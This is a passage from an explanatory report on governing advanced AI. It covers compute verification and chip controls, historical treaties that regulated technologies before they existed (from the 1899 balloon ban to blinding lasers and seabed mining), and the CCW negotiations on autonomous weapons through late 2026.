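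Undeclared chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Satellites can look for the cooling equipment that large data centres need. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, about enough power for 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling unit that hotels and supermarkets have.

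By the hardware formula, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of top speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would need about nine and a half months. Satellites alone therefore could not enforce a limit at that level, let alone the lowest limits in draft international agreements, some of which are ten times stricter. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that tried to hide a site might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

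Inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre record its work, that inspectors rerun samples to check the records, and that the operator show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 could keep fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send answers to customers but too slow for efficient training across many groups.

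Several problems remain unsolved:

- Inspectors can rerun secret work only in a data centre that both sides trust, and building one is difficult.
- Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a government might divide a forbidden run among data centres that each look too small to matter.
- A country could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one. Secure hardware could confirm that the two are the same, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.
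- Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after a violation.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of research, but they were fairly optimistic because physical access can replace much of the missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a building and interview its staff do not need a chip that reports its own location. Protection for whistleblowers could also begin at once. The obstacle is then political, because a government would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most valuable laboratories.

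### Chip controls as an international tool

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory that AI chips need. If the governments that host these companies agreed, they could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, as a last resort, halt production.

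A small group of states could therefore influence countries far beyond its territory by withholding chips. But that would give those countries a strong reason to build their own chip industries, so the group might also have to offer something in return. Baker suggests giving countries that accept the limits access to the most advanced AI systems, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

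Chip controls cannot undo the spread of the millions of chips already in use, or of copied models, which can run on any suitable hardware. The value of these controls also depends on dangerous abilities still needing a lot of computation. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to remain workable as that amount falls, because each chip has its own record, but hidden sites would become steadily harder to find. If a dangerous ability could eventually run on a home computer, inspectors would have too many machines to watch. Until then, chip controls can delay the spread of the abilities that need the most computation and help states check whether others are keeping their promises.

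## Treaties written before a technology existed

States have regulated technologies that did not yet exist, although critics of rules on future AI sometimes argue that law cannot do this. They restricted bombing from the air before the first aeroplane flew, and in 1982 they set royalties for a seabed mining industry that has still not begun. It is harder to say whether such rules work once the technology arrives. States have followed some for decades but stopped following others when the technology became useful, and several have never been tested.

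### Balloons and the Hague conference of 1899

Armies had used balloons on a small scale before 1899, and there was much speculation about aircraft in war, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. At a peace conference in The Hague that year, states agreed to a five-year ban on launching projectiles or explosives from balloons. The text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross published as *Declaration (IV,1)*, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". That phrase was broad enough to include the aeroplane, which the Wright brothers first flew in 1903.

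A subcommittee had voted for a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons, but William Crozier, a US Army captain, persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. Frederick Holls, a member of the US delegation, explained in *The Peace Conference at The Hague* that balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs might hit people unconnected with the fighting and gain the attacker nothing. He wrote that states wanted to be free to reconsider if inventors improved balloons.

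The Dutch government's treaty database lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among the parties to the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, but not Britain. The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it stopped applying if a non-party joined the war. It expired in September 1905. In 1907, states renewed it until a third peace conference, which never met, so the renewed ban is formally still in force. But aircraft had improved by 1907, and Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewal. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911.

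The drafters had foreseen new flying machines, so a lack of foresight does not explain the failure. States gave up bombing from the air while it was nearly useless and reclaimed the right to do it when it became useful. Royse, who studied aerial bombardment between the world wars, thought that only utility would limit the use of aircraft. Other votes in 1899 fit that view. Russia was the only great power to support a ban on automatic muskets, which no army had yet adopted. Russia also wanted to prohibit new means of destruction based on electricity and chemistry, whatever they turned out to be, but the conference set the question aside.

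The conference banned projectiles that spread poison gas. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the delegates overlooked gas released from canisters, a loophole Germany used in the First World War.

### From the Baruch Plan to nuclear inspectors

In 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and nobody had a nuclear power station. That June the US delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. The authority would license safer work and inspect any country, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

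The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards, which would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check for secret programmes. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still held the only bombs. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

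President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, but on a much smaller scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) started in 1957, just as the first nuclear power stations were opening. It promoted civilian nuclear technology and checked that states did not divert the material under its supervision to weapons. It owned no mines, and at first it inspected only what states submitted to it. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 greatly expanded its work by requiring parties without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the agency drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

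The agency therefore gained its powers over four decades, often after a failure had shown the need for them. That was better than the Baruch Plan, which produced nothing, but it was slow. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, four years before the non-proliferation treaty opened for signature.

### Weapons in space, on the seabed and in the weather

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It also bans military bases on the Moon and claims of sovereignty there. At the time, both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and satellites and could have put the weapons in orbit, but nobody had yet landed on the Moon. Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 116 parties to the treaty.

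No state is known to have broken the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, though the Soviet Union came close. It tested a missile system designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. The United States chose not to treat this as a breach. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied this but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. For most of the treaty's history, neither superpower gave up much by complying, because missiles on land and in submarines could already reach any target.

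The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Such weapons were feasible but would have been hard to maintain and protect. Missile submarines, which the treaty does not cover, were a better way to hide weapons under the sea. Nobody has reported a violation of the treaty.

The 1977 convention on environmental modification covers techniques that mostly did not exist at the time. The United States had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War to wash out enemy supply routes, but the negotiators also had in mind artificial earthquakes, tsunamis and changes to ocean currents. The convention bans the hostile use of any technique that manipulates natural processes and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects on another party. In an accompanying understanding, the negotiators defined "widespread" as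 several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" as several months or about a season.

These thresholds are based on effects, so they apply to any method that produces them, including methods invented later. They also leave room for smaller operations, since an army could argue that a week of induced rain over one valley falls below them. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. No state appears to have done so, but this is weak evidence that the convention works, because nobody can cause an earthquake on demand.

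### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 deals with a more distant prospect, mining on the Moon. It declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind. The parties promise to set up an international regime for mining when it is "about to become feasible", so the drafters avoided guessing what it would look like.

Most states with ambitions in space have not joined the Moon Agreement. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) lists 17 parties. The United States, Russia and China have not joined, France and India signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* contrasts the treaty with the Artemis Accords, a non-binding framework for lunar exploration that gained 24 signatories in less than three years.

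Joining the Moon Agreement was a significant commitment even though the treaty left the details for later. A state that joined would accept in principle that lunar resources belong to everyone, without knowing how much a future regime would require it to share. That was easy for countries with no space programme, but others had reason not to commit before they knew the terms.

### Deep-sea mining

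The drafters of the seabed mining rules settled the details early. Large areas of the deep ocean floor hold polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s companies tested equipment for collecting them, and many people expected commercial mining within a decade or two. Developing countries feared that a few rich states would take the minerals, and countries with nickel mines on land feared falling prices.

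Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, put the deep seabed beyond national borders under an International Seabed Authority. It also tried to design the industry in advance:

- A company that wanted a mine had to propose an area large enough for two, and the Authority would reserve half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining company.
- Companies had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology elsewhere.
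- A company would pay $1 million a year from the start of its contract. If it chose to pay only a royalty once mining began, the rate was 5% of the metals' value for ten years and 12% after that.
- A formula tied the total output of seabed nickel to growth in world demand.

The formula capped the combined nickel output of seabed mines at the growth in annual nickel consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If consumption had risen by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 100,000 tonnes since, the ceiling would have been 160,000 tonnes a year (100,000 + 0.6 × 100,000). Negotiators also specified the statistical method for estimating the trend in consumption.

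Metal prices were weak in the 1980s, mines on land met demand, and nobody started a mine on the seabed. Meanwhile most industrialised countries refused to ratify the convention. The United Nations began new consultations, which identified nine areas of difficulty, including the Enterprise, technology transfer, the production limit and the financial terms.

The resulting 1994 agreement rewrote Part XI before any mining had taken place under it. The text in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (2015) removes compulsory technology transfer and fixed royalties, and bases production on "sound commercial principles" and ordinary trade rules. The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). Brown (1995), in *The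 1994 Agreement on the Implementation of Part XI*, saw it as removing the obstacle that had kept the main industrial powers out. Most of them joined, but the United States did not.

Commercial-scale deep-sea mining has not begun. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, report that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has 172 parties and that the International Seabed Authority has approved 32 exploration contracts. The Authority has not finished its rules for commercial mining. The 1994 agreement lets a state that wants to start mining set a two-year deadline for those rules. Nauru did so in 2021, but the Authority missed the 2023 deadline. Forty-six countries want to slow or stop the industry because so little is known about the damage it could cause. IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules* reports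 that other members complained about the delay in July 2026.

The United States allows its companies to mine the international seabed under its own law, which Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure until states had negotiated the convention. The act is still in force because the United States never ratified the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes an application by the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. The company expected a decision by early 2027. Its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority for part of the same area.

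Those two subsidiaries are also suing the Authority over an inquiry into whether they have complied with their contracts. In July 2026 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the Authority to give them the information they had requested. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) calls this the first use of a dispute-settlement power that had existed since 1994.

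Most of the economic detail in the 1982 convention was therefore wrong or unacceptable, but the basic principle and the institution have lasted. At the Authority's July 2026 session, its members unanimously supported its exclusive mandate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). They gave up little by supporting it while mining was unprofitable. They are only now dealing with a state that intends to allow mining outside the convention.

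Customary law may cover part of the gap. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the United States must still prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects in advance, because these duties, unlike the rules on sharing the minerals, bind states that never joined the convention.

### Blinding lasers

The usual example of a successful early ban is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected. Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the issue as an ICRC lawyer, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

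Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held four expert meetings on what laser weapons could do, how they damaged the eye and how blindness compared with other war injuries. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Many governments that had no plans for the weapons were indifferent. Sweden nevertheless got the subject onto the agenda of a conference that France had requested mainly to tighten the rules on landmines. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

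In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese company, marketed a portable laser with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. Its stated purpose was to jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because governments could no longer treat the weapon as a distant possibility. Human Rights Watch published details of ten active or dormant American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban.

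The protocol prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. The last clause rules out the French delegation's reading of "specifically" as "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer avoid the ban by adding a second function. No delegation proposed to define the weapon by its technical characteristics, so engineers could not escape the ban by changing the design.

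Delegates did include one number when they defined blindness as a visual acuity below 20/200, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told them that this scale measured blurred vision, as in cataracts, and was a poor measure of laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a number for judging violations, and this was the only internationally recognised scale. The EU's limit of 10^25 FLOP was a similar choice, since it is easy to apply but only loosely related to the danger.

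Other compromises weakened the protocol. The final text bans use and transfer but not production. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The text also allows blindness that range-finders and other military lasers cause incidentally, though states must take feasible precautions against it.

In October 1995 the Pentagon ended its rifle-mounted laser programme, and there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn its product. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) took effect in July 1998 and has 109 parties. CNAS judges that the ban has worked remarkably well so far.

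The ban on blinding lasers did not entirely predate the weapon. British warships had carried lasers capable of blinding in the early 1980s, and others were almost ready for sale in 1995. Legal and illegal lasers are also harder to separate than they seem, because a laser that only dazzles at long range can blind permanently at close range. CNAS suspects that if permitted lasers began to blind soldiers by accident in a future war, armies would soon start blinding them on purpose.

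### Human cloning

Scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, which suggested that human cloning might be possible. In January 1998, the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding protocol that prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". It took effect in 2001, and about two dozen states have ratified it. Each country decides what "human being" means, so a party can still allow research on cloned embryos.

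The United Nations had less success in negotiating a treaty on human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a ban on cloning to produce a baby, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which countries such as Britain wanted to permit. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, and states still disagree about when cloning is incompatible with it.

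Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but the rules may have had little to do with it, because the procedure would be dangerous for mother and child and few people want it. The UN talks show that a binding ban can fail even when nearly everyone agrees on its core, if some governments will accept it only alongside a more controversial measure.

### Why some early bans held

CNAS summarises two of the main studies of why some weapons bans succeed, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Both say that a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important factor. States resist giving up a weapon that does something no other weapon can. Watts adds that weapons are also hard to restrict if they are already widely used or if field hospitals know how to treat the wounds they cause. Crootof finds that a ban is more likely to succeed if it is narrow and clear and if the states that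 make the weapon join it. She thinks public campaigns can help but are far from decisive.

CNAS combines these findings into two questions. The first is whether states want the restraint, given the weapon's military value and how horrible they consider it. The second is whether they can make it work, which depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armies can obey it in practice, whether states can detect violations and how many states have to agree. The table shows how some of these factors applied to the early bans.

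| Ban | Military or other value | Clarity of the line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Low at first, then high | Clear | Expired, and most great powers refused to renew it |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low, since missiles could do the same | Fairly clear | No known breach |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Low, since submarines were better | Clear | No known breach |
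| Hostile environmental modification, 1977 | Low, since most of it was impossible | Vague for small effects | Hardly tested |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Moderate, with other lasers still allowed | Clear for purpose-built weapons | Held so far |

Substitutes explain much of this. A state barred from putting warheads in orbit still had missiles, and an army without blinding lasers could still dazzle or shoot enemy soldiers. But once aircraft were reliable, nothing else could do what a bomber did.

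Verification seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The laser protocol has no inspectors, and states that suspect a breach of the seabed or environmental treaties can only investigate for themselves and complain to the Security Council. These arrangements were probably adequate because states had little reason to cheat. The Baruch Plan concerned the most valuable weapon of its time, so both sides demanded far stronger guarantees and could not agree on them.

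CNAS also finds that complete bans work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. It counts the ban on blinding lasers as complete, although states may still make them and may still blind people incidentally. For weapons not yet developed, it recommends basing rules on the weapon's intended purpose, because drafters are unlikely to predict the technical details. The laser protocol and the gas canisters of the First World War both support this advice. The balloon ban shows that even a well-drafted rule will fail if major powers no longer want it.

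### Did anybody want these weapons?

A sceptic could say that early bans succeed only when they forbid something nobody wants. The space, seabed and environmental treaties largely fit this description, and their success is weak evidence of what law can do, because the parties might have behaved the same way without them. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, similarly finds that attempts to ban technologies central to military power usually collapse.

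Blinding lasers are the best evidence against the sceptic's view that states give up only weapons they do not want. One army was about to buy them and a Chinese company was trying to sell them, but both appear to have stopped when states agreed the protocol banning them. The US government had opposed the ban earlier the same year. However, states wanted blinding lasers less than they wanted bombers or nuclear missiles. Chemical weapons are another counterexample. CNAS considers them useful in battle, if only because they force enemy troops to fight in gas masks, yet most states have given them up.

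CNAS attributes much of this restraint to fear that an enemy would reply in kind. That fear can sustain a ban on a weapon with some value, but only when both sides can retaliate. CNAS notes that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with gas.

A treaty can fail even when the activity it restricts has little present value, because governments also consider what they might give up later. Lunar mining was worth nothing in 1979, but the main space powers still rejected the Moon Agreement because of what mining might be worth in the future. A time limit is one way to address this concern. The 1899 Hague ban on launching explosives from balloons lasted only five years, which made it easier to accept but also easier to abandon.

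An early ban can also keep demand from growing. Once an army has bought a weapon and trained soldiers to use it, officers and manufacturers have an interest in keeping it. In 1995 the Pentagon could cancel the rifle-mounted laser before full production began. Ten years later the army might have had thousands in service.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

CNAS points out that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compares a "no AI" rule to a promise in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. States did, however, restrict particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. The precedents therefore support bans on defined uses of AI much better than they support limits on general-purpose models.

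A ban based on a weapon's purpose is also harder to apply to a model. A blinding laser has to be designed to blind people, so its purpose identifies it as a weapon. But a general-purpose model can become good at hacking from being trained to write software, and a ban on models "specifically designed" for hacking would miss it. Drafters would have to rely on tests of what the model can do, and capabilities are difficult to measure.

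Most early bans were also easy because the banned technologies had little value, whereas general-purpose AI is already in wide use and governments expect it to bring wealth and military strength. Nuclear energy and seabed mining are closer precedents than blinding lasers, since both promised civilian benefits that states wanted to keep. In both cases, states had to build a permanent institution and then revise its powers or rules over decades.

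Some uses of AI still resemble the successful cases. A state that keeps AI out of its nuclear launch decisions gives up little, because people can make those decisions. But CNAS doubts that a state could observe how its adversary uses AI in nuclear command, whereas a satellite launch is visible. Even if inspectors could examine the software, the state could change it after they left.

Most of these treaties restrain governments, and a defence ministry can end its own weapons programme with one order, but the leading AI models belong to companies. The Outer Space Treaty offers a precedent, because Article VI makes each state responsible for its private space activities and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise them. A similar article in an AI treaty would settle whether a government answers for a developer on its territory.

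A company can get around such an arrangement by applying to a state outside it, as The Metals Company did for seabed mining after first working through the Authority's system. An AI developer could also look for a government that had not joined the treaty. It would need chips and electricity there as well as a permit, so the states that control the supply of advanced chips could make the move difficult.

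Timing may be the most important difference. Seabed mining arrived so late that states could correct their 1982 mistakes before any mining began, but the abilities of AI models have grown faster than states usually negotiate treaties. States had less than a year to act usefully on blinding lasers, between the first sales leaflet and the first large order. They could use that time because Sweden and the ICRC had already spent nine years collecting evidence and drafting texts on a weapon that most governments thought would never exist.

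## Autonomous weapons, from future to present technology

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners began calling for a ban on them in 2012, when few armies had much use for them. By August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) was describing them as "already a reality", and states had still not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The weapons reached the battlefield while diplomats were discussing them, so the talks are a test of whether starting early is enough to regulate a new technology.

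### The talks from 2012 to 2023

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons before they existed. It cited predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. In October, campaign groups had formed the coalition now called Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in April 2013. That spring Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, asked states to stop developing the weapons until they had agreed on rules.

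States took the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework convention with five protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon, including the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block a decision. Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the parties have adopted no new protocol since 2003.

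The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles were not binding and prohibited nothing new.

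The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It stressed the urgency of the problem and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, but it did not open negotiations. A month earlier, the CCW's parties had told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument". According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible. The group finished in September 2026, on the final day of its last session.

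### A weapon defined by what it does

Diplomats define a "killer robot" by its function, although the phrase suggests a machine soldier. By that definition, such weapons existed before the campaign against them. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. In 2012, campaigners were mainly worried about a newer kind of weapon that could hunt people in places where civilians live.

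The expert group argued for a decade about the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and others thought it unnecessary because the law of war does not distinguish between weapons by how deadly they are. A robot that only wounds people or destroys bridges could still break that law.

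The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The version agreed in September 2026 covers systems that can cause death but excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and time, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

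That exclusion matters in Ukraine. Suppose an operator sees a tank on a video feed and locks a drone onto it, and software steers the drone for the last kilometre after jamming cuts the radio link. The drone probably falls outside the definition because a person chose the target and when to attack. A drone that circles a wood for half an hour looking for anything that resembles a tank falls inside it. Both drones could be the same model with different software, so an inspector who examined only the hardware could not tell which rules applied.

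### Harm and military demand

In 2012 the evidence of harm from autonomous weapons consisted of predictions. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that armed drones in Libya had been capable of attacking without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that any had killed someone that way. By 2026 the press had reported civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine (cited in Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

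This evidence is stronger than a forecast, but it is still hard to check. According to Anews, public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. The army that launched the drone may be the only party with the records. Investigators now have to find out what a particular weapon did, whereas earlier it was uncertain whether the weapons would work and what they would do.

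Military interest in autonomous weapons grew too. A remote-controlled drone depends on its radio link, and both armies in Ukraine jam such links heavily. A drone that can finish an attack alone still works when its link is jammed, and one soldier can launch several without steering each one. Past weapons bans held mainly where armies had substitutes. Armies could easily do without autonomy when the talks began, but jamming has made it harder to replace.

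Russia and the United States also argue that autonomy can protect civilians. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the weapons already had big advantages in this respect, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A more accurate weapon could well kill fewer bystanders. The Red Cross replies that users often cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will strike, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. Outsiders cannot use casualty figures to settle the matter while they do not know which attacks were autonomous. The UN human rights office adds that criminals and armed groups may get hold of weapons that target people, a danger that accuracy would make worse.

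### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that a British campaign group introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions would require a person to understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will attack, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to stop it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control in name only, such as when an officer approves a computer's suggested targets every few seconds with no time to check them.

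Almost nobody in the talks defends weapons without any human control, but states disagree over who decides how much is enough. US policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation. Russia says that human control is important but that each state should choose its form and methods. Under either approach, a state could conclude that it had kept control, and other states would have no standard by which to dispute that.

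The elements agreed in September go some way towards a standard. 日本時事新聞 reports that they call on states to:

- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- set suitable limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation
- make it possible, where feasible, to switch a weapon off
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much

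They also repeat the 2019 principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. These measures describe what control involves in much more detail than the principles did. But they give no figures for duration or area, so one commander could consider ten minutes over a single field a suitable limit while another allowed six hours over a whole district.

US and Russian opposition put even this text in doubt on the final day, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group adopted the text by consensus that evening. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft anyway and leave improvements to treaty negotiations.

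The Red Cross wants two prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and one on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Neither prohibition is in the agreed elements, although the Red Cross says the first had wide support. It thinks the group mostly restated general principles of the law of war. That seems a fair description of the agreed prohibitions, but it understates the operational limits.

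### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. They considered three proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed a protocol within two years. The United States proposed a non-binding document and a five-year mandate. The table compares the proposals with the decision, using 日本時事新聞's account of the conference's final document.

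| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can update a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about updating is good, since amending a protocol would be slow. The argument about speed is weaker, because the protocol on blinding lasers took effect less than three years after states adopted it. At that pace, a protocol finished at the end of 2027 might have been in force in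 late 2030, about a year after the first version of the American document. But negotiators would have had to meet a one-year deadline, which looks optimistic after twelve years of talks.

The conference endorsed the September elements and gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The group will set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law, and will consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report, the group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts will have 20 meeting days in all, starting on 1 March 2027, compared with the 30 they had for writing the elements.

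Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that she also said the work would require intensive negotiation, even though the mandate avoids the word. If so, the delegates will do much the same work as treaty negotiators without having agreed that it should lead to a treaty. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol.

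### Who blocked what, and how many states wanted a treaty

Russia caused the procedural breakdown. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that on the opening day Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part in the debate, which stopped the conference from adopting an agenda. The final document records that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review the convention, but it does not name the states responsible.

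The objection to the word "negotiate" is harder to attribute, because the parties discussed it behind closed doors. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, as saying only that "some delegations" had objected. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that supporters made repeated concessions through the last night, moving from a protocol to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" and then, at about two in the morning, to one "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and "negotiate", and by half past three neither was in the text. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

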